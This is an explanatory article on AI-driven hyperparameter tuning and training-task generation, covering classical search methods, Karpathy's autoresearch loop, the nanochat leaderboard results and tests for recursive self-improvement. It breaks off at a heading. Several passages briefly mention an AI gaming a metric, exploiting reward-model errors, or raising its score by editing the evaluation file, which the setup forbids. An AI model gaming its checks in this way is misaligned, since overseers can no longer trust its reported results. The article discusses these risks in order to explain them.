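# AI systems that tune hyperparameters and write training prompts: results, limits and effects on AI development

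## What is tuned, who tunes it, and what counts as doing it better

Someone has to choose the settings for training a machine-learning model, supply the tasks the model trains on, and write the instructions it receives once trained. Engineers long did this work by hand, using search algorithms to help choose the settings. AI systems, mostly large language models, now do part of each job.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of hyperparameter tuning. Its test bed was autoresearch, a code repository in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had set a language-model agent to improve a training script. Each run trained a language model of about 50 million parameters, small by current standards, for five minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU). A run needed values for 14 settings, including a learning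 rate, which controls how far each training step moves the numbers inside the model. The default learning rate was 0.5. At one point an algorithm proposed 0.208. A second, larger language model received that proposal and the recent results, replaced it with 0.3 and changed three other settings. The small model then trained for five minutes with the new values, and its score was added to the record used to make the next proposal. The tuner is whatever makes the proposals in such a loop.

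### Weights, hyperparameters and the search

The numbers that training adjusts are the model's weights. A hyperparameter is a setting that somebody fixes before or outside training, such as the learning rate, the number of layers, or the batch size (how much data the model processes before each adjustment of its weights). Hyperparameter optimisation is the search for the settings that give the best result on a chosen measure within a budget. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, write it as one problem nested inside another:

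minimise f(λ) = M(A(D, λ), V) over all λ in Λ

Here λ is one configuration, with a value for every hyperparameter, and Λ is the search space, the set of configurations the tuner may try. The learning algorithm A takes the training data D and the configuration λ and returns a trained model. The measure M, for example an error rate, scores that model on other data, V. Computing f(λ) for a single λ takes a whole training run, and the tuner usually has no formula for f.

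Franceschi and colleagues use regularisation to explain why training should not adjust the hyperparameters along with the weights. Regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss to discourage the model from fitting the quirks of its data. If training also chose the strength of the penalty, it would always choose the smallest value available, whatever the data, because any penalty makes the loss larger. The strength therefore has to be judged on data that training did not use.

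The model learns its weights from the training data, and the tuner compares configurations on the validation data. After a few hundred comparisons, the winning configuration probably owes some of its lead to luck on that particular validation set, so an unbiased estimate of its quality needs a third set, the test data, which neither the training nor the tuner has used.

A trial is one training run, or one evaluation, with one candidate configuration. The budget limits how many trials the tuner gets, and it can be set in trials, hours or money. The unit matters because tuners given equal time can run different numbers of trials. Ferreira and colleagues gave every tuner 24 hours of GPU training time, not counting the time spent running the language models that proposed configurations. A configuration that needed more memory than the limit crashed in under 30 seconds, so a tuner that proposed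 many such configurations ran more trials in the same 24 hours.

Training also involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the data. A seed is the number that fixes a run's randomness, and repeating a run with other seeds shows how much its result varies by chance. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025), a benchmark for AI models that work with geographic data, allows at most 16 trials per dataset. It requires choosing the winner on validation data, then training that configuration five more times and scoring those runs on test data. This shows how much the results of one configuration vary, but not how much the tuner's results would vary if the search were repeated. Ferreira and colleagues tested that by running their entire 24-hour search with three seeds. Judging a tuner requires repeated searches because a winner can do well in all five runs even if the tuner would usually have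 found something worse.

The search space is either a fixed list of hyperparameters with ranges or the training code itself. In the small model's list, the number of layers could run from 4 to 24, four learning rates each had their own range, and the attention pattern (how far back in the text each layer can use information) was a choice among six options. Ferreira and colleagues extracted the list from the training code automatically but set the ranges by hand, so some human knowledge still went into the search. A tuner that edits the code can change the architecture and the training loop as well as the numbers. When one tuner works from a list and another edits code, a comparison of their results reflects both how good each tuner is and how good the configurations in its search space are.

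Hyperparameters also interact. An engineer who wants to know whether twelve layers work better than eight should find a good learning rate for each depth, since a rate that works well for one may work poorly for the other. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* would call the depth the scientific hyperparameter, the learning rate a nuisance hyperparameter, and the settings the engineer doesn't change fixed hyperparameters.

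### Validation bits per byte

For small language models the usual score in these experiments is validation bits per byte: how many bits the model needs on average to encode each byte of unseen text. Lower is better. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one, and good predictions make text cheap to store. A token that the model gave a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits, because −log₂(1/8) = 3. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, give the formula, in which pₜ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came at position t, and B is the number of bytes in the text:

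bits per byte = −(Σ log₂ pₜ) / B

Dividing by bytes does not make the score fair between models that cut text into tokens differently, though Paudel and Sheshappanavar, like many in the field, assume it does. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* with an untrained model that gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. Such a model needs log₂ V bits per token, and its score is that number times the number of tokens per byte. Paudel and Sheshappanavar report about 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and about 3.7 for one of 8,192. The untrained model therefore scores 10/2.4, or about 4.2 bits per byte, with the small vocabulary and 13/3.7, or about 3.5, with the large one. The larger vocabulary has an advantage of more than half a bit per byte before any training. This objection applies when the tuner may change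 the tokenizer, but not when every configuration uses the same one, as with the 14 settings above.

Schaeffer and Koyejo make a second point that holds for any tokenizer. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends only on which option the model rates highest, while bits per byte depends on how well the model predicts the full text of the correct answer, including its format and wording. A model can therefore encode answers in fewer bits without getting more of them right. Bits per byte measures compression, but people mostly use it as a proxy for something else. Metric gaming occurs when a tuner improves a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, whether or not anyone intended it.

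### Two things called a training prompt

A prompt is text that a language model receives as input. People use the phrase "training prompt" for two different things. One is a deployment prompt, the instruction text for a model whose weights stay fixed. For example, a shop might instruct its customer-service model to ask for an order number before it discusses a refund. Prompt optimisation, the automated search for a better deployment prompt, looks much like hyperparameter tuning because the text is the configuration and each trial runs the model on some examples and scores its outputs.

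A training prompt, in the strict sense, is an instruction, question or task that a model trains on, so that its weights change. A typical example is a mathematics problem whose answer a program can check. When an AI system writes such tasks, the model that writes them is the proposer and the model that learns by attempting them is the solver. They may be the same model.

Deployment prompts and training prompts both belong to the subject, but we can learn little about one from evidence about the other. An engineer can read a deployment prompt, edit it, and undo its effect by deleting it. The effect of a training prompt stays in the weights after the prompt is gone, and it may change behaviour unrelated to the task. Training tasks are also harder to evaluate, because someone has to train on them to find out how good they really are, whereas a deployment prompt can be scored with some runs of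 a finished model. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) groups prompts and weights together as persistent changes, because both affect later tasks in a way that correcting a single answer does not. The difference still matters a lot to someone running a loop, because a bad batch of training tasks may ruin the training run, while a bad deployment prompt can be rolled back.

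Models often learn from such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which each attempt receives a reward and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. Where a program can check the answer, the reward can be simply 1 for right and 0 for wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code with tests, formal proofs, factual questions and games among the domains that suit this approach. Open-ended helpfulness mostly has no such checker, so developers train a separate reward model on human preferences. That model only approximates those preferences, and the model being trained can exploit its errors, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out. Checkers can be flawed too, since a program can pass weak tests and still be wrong. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), initially using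 a learned reward model to score answers. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model gives eight answers and two are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the average and the comparison provides no training signal. A proposer therefore has to write tasks that the solver gets right some but not all of the time.

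### Better than whom?

"AI tunes models better than humans" can rest on any of four comparisons, and they support very different conclusions.

The easiest baseline to beat is the default configuration, the values that come with the code. Ferreira and colleagues started every tuner from the same point, Karpathy's defaults. Beating a default shows that the search found an improvement, but how impressive that is depends on where the default came from. Some defaults are the product of long work, while others are placeholders. A value that suited an hour of training on one machine may also work poorly for five minutes of training on another.

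Automated tuning can also be compared with a person's earlier tuning. Franceschi and colleagues list as a milestone of the field a 2012 experiment that compared an automated search with the settings a human expert had found by hand for an image-recognition network. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a similar comparison on its Alignment Science Blog, where researchers hand-tuned four baseline methods from previous papers. Such comparisons are uneven because the person may have stopped once the result was good enough, the number of trials often goes unrecorded, and the automated search may start from the person's results. A win for the automated search shows that the earlier tuning left room for improvement.

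To show that an AI system tunes better than a human expert, a comparison has to give both the same time, compute, starting configuration and access to past results. Five-minute trials run back to back come to 288 a day, and no person can think about each of them. The organisers therefore have to decide whether the expert may write a script or leave a search algorithm running overnight, as a competent engineer probably would, and their decision slightly changes what "human performance" means.

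Some comparisons involve no human and test the language model against a classical optimiser, a search algorithm that uses no language model. Random search is the simplest, while TPE and CMA-ES are more elaborate and use earlier results to decide where to look next. If random search also beats the expert on the same budget, then the language model's win over the expert is only weak evidence in its favour. Chen and colleagues call this type of baseline a budget-matched comparator, because it shows what the same computing resources would have achieved without the mechanism under test. For someone choosing a tuning method to use now, this is often the comparison that matters, because classical optimisers need little compute themselves and are already available.

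The four baselines have no fixed order of difficulty. A tuner could beat a skilled engineer and lose to TPE, or do the reverse, so saying that a tuner is better means little without specifying both the baseline and the budget.

### Three ways a gain can feed back into AI development

Tuning is of further interest when the system being tuned is itself an AI, because it can add to AI R&D acceleration. This is the amount by which AI capabilities improve faster because AI helps to develop AI. How much a better learning rate adds to it depends on how the gain is used.

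The gain from tuning may be limited to one model. A tuner finds settings that improve the model, the developer ships it, and the next project starts from scratch. Such a gain can be worth a lot of money, and a fair test of the model before and after tuning is enough to establish it.

A carried gain reaches the next model as well. For example, the tuner finds a learning-rate schedule on a small model, and the developer reuses it for a larger successor. Karpathy expects large laboratories to work this way, according to Fortune (2026): groups of agents tune small models, the most promising ideas move up to larger and larger ones, and people optionally contribute at the edges. Carried gains can add up over many rounds even if the tuner itself does not improve. A good final score could have come from a single lucky round, so to show that gains do add up, Chen and colleagues ask for a score at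 every retained round on one fixed set of tasks that played no part in choosing the changes.

An improver gain makes the tuner better at tuning. Recursive self-improvement would be a continuing series of such gains, in which each improved AI system is also better at making the next improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes the test as whether a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about. The loop around the 50-million-parameter model does not meet that test by itself, because a separate model, whose weights do not change, proposes the settings.

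Better and better products do not reveal an improver gain, because each round starts from a different place. Chen and colleagues propose a swap test. Take the earlier improver and the later one, give both the same starting system and the same budget, and compare what they produce. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) has a compact notation for this. If P is an improvement procedure, L₀ the common starting system and J a measure of performance, then a new procedure P′ is better than P when

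J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀))

with matched resources on both sides. Holding L₀ fixed is the whole point, since a mediocre procedure that starts from a strong system can easily turn out a better product than a good procedure that starts from a weak one.

Most talk of runaway progress rests on the claim that improver gains compound, meaning that they grow from one round to the next. A single successful swap test can't show this. It would take repeated swap tests, with all the resources used reported. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds improver gains so far only in limited settings.

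## Tuning hyperparameters with a search algorithm

Engineers automated hyperparameter tuning well before language models could help with it. To set up a search, an engineer picks the settings to tune, gives each one a range and a scale, fixes a budget and chooses an algorithm. Engineers choose the settings and ranges mostly from experience. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), a review that recommends ranges for common learning methods, treats this choice as an open problem. A range that is too narrow can leave out the best value, and one that is too wide wastes trials on poor values. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) suggests checking whether the best value found lies near the edge of its range. If it does, the engineer should probably widen the range and search again.

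Learning rates need a logarithmic scale because, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes, the best values can differ by several orders of magnitude. *PyHopper* (2022), a paper on a tuning library, gives the example of a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.1. If the tuner draws evenly from that range, half the draws land above 0.05 and only about 1% below 0.001. On a log scale, the tuner draws the exponent evenly between −5 and −1, so each factor of ten gets a quarter of the draws. Ferreira and colleagues put half of their 14 settings on a log scale, including all four learning rates and both batch sizes. They kept the number of layers and weight decay, a form of regularisation, on an ordinary scale. The range for weight decay started at zero, which a log scale can't include.

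### Grid search and random search

A grid search picks a few values for each setting and tries every combination. Seven settings with four values each require 16,384 trials. Random search draws each configuration independently from the settings' ranges and usually performs no worse.

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, explain why random search can be more efficient than grid search, using an example with two settings, only one of which affects the result. A three-by-three grid runs nine trials but tests only three values of the setting that matters, because it repeats each one with three values of the other setting. Nine random trials test nine different values of the setting that matters. A grid wastes a larger share of its trials as the number of irrelevant settings grows.

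Their experiments suggest that real tuning problems often look like this. An earlier study had tuned small neural networks on eight image-classification data sets, using grids that averaged 100 trials. Random search over roughly the same seven settings did as well or better with 8 trials. Bergstra and Bengio estimated how strongly each setting affected the score and found that only one to four of the seven mattered on any given data set. The learning rate always mattered, but which other settings did varied from one data set to the next, so nobody could have designed the right grid in advance. With random search, an engineer can also stop at any point, add machines halfway through, or ignore a crashed trial without leaving a gap in the design.

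A short calculation shows how many random trials are enough. Call a configuration good if it belongs to the best 5% of the search space. One random trial misses that region with probability 0.95, and n independent trials all miss it with probability 0.95ⁿ, so

chance of at least one good configuration = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance that at least one of n independent random trials lands in the best 5% of configurations is 1 − 0.95^n, which passes 95% at n = 59. The number of settings doesn't appear in the formula, so 59 trials are enough whether there are 3 settings or 30. But if many settings matter at once, the really good configurations may fill far less than 5% of the space, and hitting the best 1% with the same confidence takes 299 trials.

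The tuner also has to identify the good configurations among those it has sampled. *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (2026) measured how often random variation between seeds causes a ranking to miss them. Of the 100 configurations that ranked highest when averaged over 100 seeds, a ranking based on one seed missed 41%. A ranking based on ten seeds missed 25%, and even a second measurement with 100 seeds missed 17%.

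Random points also leave clumps and gaps. Sobol sequences, a standard method for spreading points more evenly, found a hidden target region a few percentage points more often than random draws in Bergstra and Bengio's simulations. *CWM* (2025), which describes a language model for code, used Sobol sequences to search batch size and learning rate at several model sizes. A wide range of values came within 1% of the best loss, and results got worse quickly outside that range. As training compute grew, the good learning rates fell and the good batch sizes rose, which is one reason to be careful when applying settings from a small model to a large one.

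### Learning from earlier trials

Random search chooses each configuration without using earlier results. Bayesian optimisation uses those results to fit a statistical model of the score that takes little compute to evaluate, then proposes the configuration that seems most worth a real training run. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which gives each untested configuration x a predicted score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The standard deviation is small near tested configurations and grows further away.

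The tuner then needs a rule that weighs a good prediction against an uncertain one. A common choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which x would beat the best score so far, counting any failure to beat it as zero. Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, give it in closed form for a score where lower is better:

EI(x) = σ(x) · [γ Φ(γ) + φ(γ)], with γ = (best score − μ(x)) / σ(x)

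Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and φ is its density. Suppose the best score so far is 0.980 bits per byte. Candidate A has a predicted score of 0.978 with a standard deviation of 0.001, so γ = 2 and the expected improvement is about 0.0020. Candidate B has a predicted score of 0.984, worse than the current best, but its standard deviation is 0.010, so γ = −0.4 and the expected improvement is about 0.0023. The tuner tries B because its greater uncertainty gives it a better chance of a large improvement. Snoek and colleagues also divided expected improvement by predicted running time, which favours trials that finish quickly.

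The cost of fitting a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of trials. It also copes badly with settings that exist only under certain conditions, such as the width of a third layer in a network that may have two. In 2011, Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, introduced the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) to deal with both problems. TPE sorts past trials by score and splits them, in their experiments into the best 15% and the rest. It estimates how densely each group covers the search space, calling the density of the good group l(x) and that of the rest g(x). It then draws a number of candidates from l and proposes the one with the highest ratio

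l(x) / g(x)

This ratio is enough to maximise expected improvement because TPE treats all trials in the good group alike, so only the chance of landing in that group matters. If a region is three times as dense among the good trials as among the rest, a trial there has about a 35% chance of being good (0.15 × 3 / (0.15 × 3 + 0.85)), compared with 15% on average. After 200 trials, TPE took about 10 seconds to propose the next one, while the Gaussian process took about 150 seconds.

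CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, has no model of the score at all. It keeps a bell-shaped cloud of probability over the search space and moves the cloud towards better results. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, writes each new configuration as

x = m + σ · N(0, C)

where m is the centre of the cloud, σ is the overall step size (not the σ(x) above), and N(0, C) is a random draw whose shape depends on the covariance matrix C. In each round the algorithm draws a batch of configurations, ranks them, and moves m to a weighted average of the best. If recent moves of m point the same way, σ grows so that the search covers ground faster. If they cancel out, σ shrinks. The matrix C stretches the cloud along directions that have recently paid off. When a larger batch size works only with a larger learning rate, for instance, the cloud can tilt so that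 the two rise together.

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of results, so an extremely bad score has no more effect than any other last-place score. It was designed for continuous numbers and doesn't naturally handle unordered choices such as the attention pattern. It can also settle in a region that is better than its surroundings but not the best overall. In three 24-hour runs by Ferreira and colleagues, its best scores ranged from 0.9741 to 0.9829 bits per byte, starting from a default of about 0.991.

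The same experiment shows how much a search algorithm gains by using the results of its earlier trials. Configurations that ran out of memory received a score of 100, while working ones scored about 1 (lower is better). Random search, which ignores earlier results, ran out of memory on 56% of its trials, compared with 16% for CMA-ES and 11% for TPE. On average, random search ended with a score of 0.9873 and TPE with 0.9768.

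### Stopping poor runs early

Another way to save compute is to stop unpromising trials early, since many bad configurations look bad within minutes. Successive halving gives every configuration a short run, drops the worst, and uses the compute saved to train the rest for longer. Despite its name, the usual version keeps the best third of configurations in each round, not half.

*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a full training run takes 81 units. The search trains 81 configurations for 1 unit each, then the best 27 for 3 units each, the best 9 for 9, the best 3 for 27, and the last one for the full 81. Each of the five rounds uses 81 units, for a total of 405, compared with 6,561 (81 × 81) for training every configuration to the end. The total falls to 297 if each surviving configuration resumes from where it stopped instead of starting again.

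Successive halving can discard the best configuration if it starts slowly. A low learning rate, for example, often gives poor results early and good results late, so it may be dropped after one unit out of 81. Nobody knows beforehand how well early scores predict final ones, so Hyperband runs several versions of successive halving, called brackets, with different amounts of early stopping. The example above is the most aggressive bracket. The least aggressive trains 5 configurations to the end, which is plain random search. When Li and colleagues tuned a small digit-recognition network, the second most aggressive bracket did best, and Hyperband came close to it without anyone having to know in advance which bracket to choose.

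On three other image data sets, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search. On two of them, however, repeating only the most aggressive bracket beat every other method, including Hyperband, which hedges by using several brackets. On the third, a Bayesian method with early stopping did better than Hyperband, which suggests that combining the two ideas might help.

Hyperband draws its configurations at random, so its advantage over random search fades once the budget is large. *BOHB* (Falkner, Klein and Hutter, 2018) keeps Hyperband's schedule but draws most configurations from a model much like TPE's. TPE estimates densities for one setting at a time, whereas BOHB estimates a single density over all of them to capture their interactions better. It bases its model on the longest runs for which it has enough results, so longer runs can correct misleading results from short ones.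 In the paper's tests, BOHB often found good configurations more than ten times faster than Bayesian optimisation, and it overtook Hyperband at large budgets.

BOHB still draws a fixed share of configurations at random, which limits how much slower than random search it can be in the worst case. With a third of the draws random and five brackets, it could be 15 times slower if the short runs were thoroughly misleading. *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) lists the need for representative short runs as the method's one limitation. Anyone who uses five-minute runs to tune a much longer one also assumes that the short runs are representative.

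### Changing settings during a run

All these methods choose a configuration before training starts. The best learning rate often changes during training, so engineers usually use a fixed schedule, such as a slow decline. Population-based training searches for the schedule while the models train.

In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) train a few dozen models at once with different settings. In one version, when a model ranks in the bottom 20% at a checkpoint, the algorithm replaces its weights and settings with those of a model from the top 20%. The algorithm then multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8 at random and resumes training. With enough machines to train all the models in parallel, the whole search takes about as long as one training run.

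Population Based Training, which changes hyperparameters during training, raised the average score of game-playing agents on a set of 3D tasks to 106% of human players' performance, compared with 93% for random search. Both methods used 40 agents. English-to-German translation was a harder test because the baseline had already been tuned extensively by hand and with Bayesian optimisation. The score on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 22.30 to 22.65. The learning-rate schedule it found closely resembled the one people had designed by hand, so much of the benefit was in avoiding the manual work. In the 3D tasks, training with the final settings from the start gave worse results than letting them change, so the schedule itself mattered.

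The method is greedy because it favours whichever models currently perform best. Populations of 10 or fewer gave erratic and sometimes poor results, while 20 to 40 worked reliably.

### Early comparisons with experts

Claims that algorithms tune hyperparameters better than people are more than a decade old. The first careful comparisons used deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network with up to 32 hyperparameters. Researchers had tuned these networks in 2007 using judgment and small grid searches, with an average of 41 trials per data set. Bergstra and Bengio then ran 128 trials of random search. It did better than the researchers on one data set, equally well on four and worse on three.

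Bergstra and colleagues then tested their new algorithms on two of the harder data sets. One task was to tell whether a white shape was convex, and the other was to read rotated digits on photographic backgrounds. The table gives the test error of the best network from each search.

| Search | Trials | Error, convex shapes | Error, rotated digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | up to 200 | 14.13% | 44.55% |
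| Gaussian process | up to 200 | 16.70% | 47.08% |
| Experts, with grids | 82 and 27 | 18.63% | 47.39% |
| Random search | up to 200 | 18.97% | 50.52% |

TPE won clearly on both, but the comparison was uneven because the algorithms had more trials and a wider search space than the experts, and only TPE could go beyond the initial ranges. On the digits, the Gaussian process and the experts were practically tied. Both algorithms needed up to 80 trials to match results that the experts had reached with 82 and 27, so the experts were at least as efficient per trial. The algorithms' advantage was that they could easily run more trials.

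The best-known result came from Snoek and colleagues a year later. The researcher Alex Krizhevsky had carefully tuned an image-recognition network to an 18% error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, which equalled the best published result. Bayesian optimisation over nine settings reached an error of 14.98%, with a learning rate about a hundred times smaller than Krizhevsky's. Snoek and colleagues also improved on two grid searches. For a model that sorts Wikipedia articles by topic, the grid had 288 configurations and took 60 to 120 processor-days, and Bayesian optimisation found better settings with a fraction of the trials. It was also much more efficient than a grid of 1,400 configurations for a model that finds patterns in protein sequence data.

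Li and colleagues could not reproduce the CIFAR-10 figure, even after the original researchers sent them the winning settings. Their own best configuration for the same kind of network, found with Hyperband and retrained on all the available data, had an error rate of 17.0%, which still beats the expert, but by one percentage point instead of three. Snoek and colleagues also don't report how many configurations Krizhevsky had tried, so it is unclear from their paper whether the two searches had similar budgets.

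### What a search algorithm cannot do

*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard methods generally assume a fixed search space and fairly clean numerical feedback. A search algorithm therefore can't add a setting that its search space leaves out. If the training script uses one learning rate for every layer, TPE will never try a separate rate for the first layer, however many trials it runs.

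The search algorithm also cannot read an error log. An engineer who sees an out-of-memory message will reduce the batch size or model size and try again. The algorithm receives only a bad score, such as the 100 in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, and learns to avoid that part of the space only after repeated crashes. A run that fails because of a missing file gets the same score, so the algorithm may wrongly avoid a good configuration.

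A classical optimiser also can't use published knowledge directly. Thousands of papers describe which learning rates suit which networks, but an engineer has to turn that knowledge into numbers first, by narrowing a range or starting from a configuration that worked before. A language model can draw on the published knowledge itself, though that doesn't guarantee that it finds better settings.

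## Tuning hyperparameters with a language-model agent

Besides past scores, a language-model tuner can use the training code, a written statement of the goal and the error log of a crashed run. The model reads this material and proposes a change, which the tuner tests in a trial run. If the score improves, the tuner keeps the change. Otherwise, it restores the previous version and the model proposes a different change.

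### From asking for settings to editing code

Zhang and colleagues tried a simple form of this in 2023, using a language model in place of the whole search algorithm. They prompted the model for hyperparameter values, ran a trial with those values, and included the result in the next prompt.

LLAMBO (Liu et al., 2024) keeps Bayesian optimisation but uses a language model to predict scores and propose candidates, both in natural language (Li, 2026, *Greedy Is a Strong Default*). The prompt lists past trials, each with its settings and score. To predict a score, LLAMBO adds an untested configuration and has the language model fill in the missing score. Several answers to the same prompt give the average and spread used to calculate expected improvement. To propose candidates, LLAMBO names a target score and has the language model write settings that might reach it. The method helps most early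 in a search, when a Gaussian process has only a few results to fit.

Both methods search among settings that a person has listed. A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, can also try settings that aren't on the list. For example, it could write a few lines of code to give the first layer its own learning rate.

### The autoresearch loop

Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, has three main files. A person writes program.md, a page of instructions in plain English. The agent edits train.py, about 630 lines that contain the model, the optimiser and the training loop. The third file, prepare.py, supplies the data and computes the score. The agent may not edit this file, because an agent that can change the evaluation can raise its score by making the test easier. *Autoresearch*, by programmerraja, explains that prepare.py also trains the tokenizer.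 Scores in bits per byte are therefore comparable between trials.

Karpathy's instructions also cover how to read results and what to do after a crash, and they include an order, in capital letters, never to stop. The software company Verdent highlights the rule that a tiny improvement isn't worth keeping if it makes the code ugly, while deleting code without losing performance is always a win.

In a hypothetical trial that follows the steps Data Science Dojo sets out, the best score so far is 0.998 bits per byte. The agent has read the instructions and all of train.py, which is short enough to fit in its input. It guesses that the model makes too few weight updates in five minutes and that a smaller batch would allow more. (Halving the batch size gave one of the early gains in Karpathy's own runs.) The agent reduces the batch size in train.py and runs the script, sending all output to a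 log file. Training stops after five minutes, and the agent reads the validation score and peak memory use from the log. If the score has improved to 0.990, the agent saves the edit in git, which stores the code's history, and the next trial starts from the smaller batch. If the score has worsened to 0.999, the agent restores the old batch size.

Schmid writes in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* that the agent runs roughly 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. He adds that the agent uses git as its memory, reading the history of earlier attempts before planning the next one.

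Giving every trial five minutes makes the results comparable whatever the agent changes, but it also favours whatever learns fastest in that time on that particular machine. The New Guard, a blog that ran the loop on its own graphics card, found that deeper models did worse because each step took longer, so fewer steps fitted into the time. Every structural change that added computation did worse for the same reason, including a component that is standard in large models. Some of those changes might well improve results in a longer run.

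The keep-or-revert rule keeps any change that improves the score, even if the improvement is no larger than chance would explain. A commenter in a Hacker News thread started by simonpure noticed that the last "improvement" retained in the chart Karpathy published with the project was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. Changing the seed doesn't improve the training method, so that gain was luck, and only repeat runs can catch such cases.

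The loop also has no step for rechecking accepted changes, although a change that helped at first can become harmful after later ones. The AI company Prime Intellect set agents to work on a similar contest to train a small model in fewer steps, then removed the accumulated changes one at a time. The most thorough of these clean-ups, which also included some retuning, cut the record by about 20 more steps because some components had become harmful. The clean-ups took only about 5% of all runs, so they seem well worth adding to such a loop.

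### Karpathy's two-day run

In one overnight run, the agent ran 126 experiments and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, according to VentureBeat. The better-known result comes from a longer run on nanochat, Karpathy's code for training small language models cheaply. The agent worked on a 12-layer model for about two days, tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. Karpathy then applied the kept changes together to a 24-layer model, which reached its target in 11% less time.

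nanochat's *Leaderboard* records how many hours a machine with eight H100 GPUs needs to train a model that beats GPT-2 on a combined score over 22 tests. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. All five leaderboard entries are from 2026.

| Date | Hours | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | first entry |
| 2 February | 2.91 | lower-precision arithmetic |
| 5 February | 2.76 | batch size doubled |
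| 3 March | 2.02 | new training data |
| 9 March | 1.80 | the agent's changes |

The agent's changes saved more time than either of the February changes, which cut 4% and 5%, but much less than the 27% that came with the new data. Karpathy had swapped the dataset many times without success before a user found the one that worked. In the public version of autoresearch, the agent may not edit the file that handles the data, so an agent under those rules could not have made the largest improvement in the table.

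Most of the 11% comes from training on less text. Karpathy cut the training text from 9.5 to 8.7 tokens per parameter, about 8%, because the improved model needed less to reach the same quality. He ran the new version five times. It averaged 0.2690 on the combined score, comfortably above GPT-2's 0.2565, and its validation score was 0.71808 bits per byte, almost the same as the previous entry's 0.71854. He needed several runs because the combined score is noisy. Three of seven identical runs of the previous version fell short of GPT-2. The repeated runs are better evidence than most reports of such loops offer. However, Karpathy used a private version of autoresearch, so other people can't repeat the search, though they can inspect the code it produced.

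gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a blog's retelling of Karpathy's announcement, lists six of the agent's larger changes. Two of them fixed oversights in Karpathy's code. One was in attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens when the model predicts the next one. The code normalised the vectors used to compute those weights but left out a multiplier, so attention spread too thinly over many tokens. The agent added the multiplier, which shifts weight towards the tokens with the highest match scores. For example, if two tokens have scores of 1 and 2, the usual formula gives the second token 73% of the weight, and doubling both scores raises its share to 88%. The other oversight was that the value embeddings, extra learned vectors that feed into attention, had no regularisation.

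The remaining four were settings that already existed and that the agent retuned:

- how far back the layers with limited attention could look
- the "betas" of the AdamW optimiser, which control how quickly it forgets past gradients
- the schedule for weight decay
- the initialisation of the weights

None of the six was a new idea. According to gu-log, Karpathy called the improvements real but not novel or groundbreaking research. TPE or CMA-ES could have tuned the last four if someone had listed them with sensible ranges, but neither could have added the missing multiplier, because the code had no setting for it.

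The agent did write new code in a second round, after Karpathy told it to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a community project for training a small model as fast as possible. By his account, the agent did a lot more tuning but also wrote several architecture changes, at least two of which helped, and the time fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. These changes were new to nanochat, but the agent had looked for them in other people's work. In the thread that simonpure started, Karpathy attributed the lack of novel research half to the models' capability and half to the skill of the people using them. Other agents also seem to tend towards tuning. According to Backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench*, a short notice of a benchmark based on months of human work, coding agents mostly tuned hyperparameters and recovered 9.3% of the progress that people had made.

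The 11% figure compares the agent's result with code that an expert, Karpathy, had already tuned. It doesn't show how the agent would compare with an expert given the same two days and the same GPUs. The agent also benefited from Karpathy's earlier work, because it started from his settings. Still, it is impressive that an unsupervised agent found savings, some of them from fixing simple mistakes, since Karpathy has trained neural networks for about two decades and thought this project was in good shape. It is unknown whether he could have found the same savings by spending two more days on nothing else.

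The run also did not include a classical optimiser. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some critics saw little more than a rediscovery of AutoML, the older practice of automating the choice of models and settings. Karpathy answered that the older search over network designs was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has access to the internet. However, most of the large gains listed above needed little of that capability. Ferreira and colleagues later used autoresearch to compare the two approaches directly. Karpathy also conceded that the work gets far more complex at the scale of the leading laboratories, whose training code is orders of magnitude longer than 630 lines.

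### Shopify and other users

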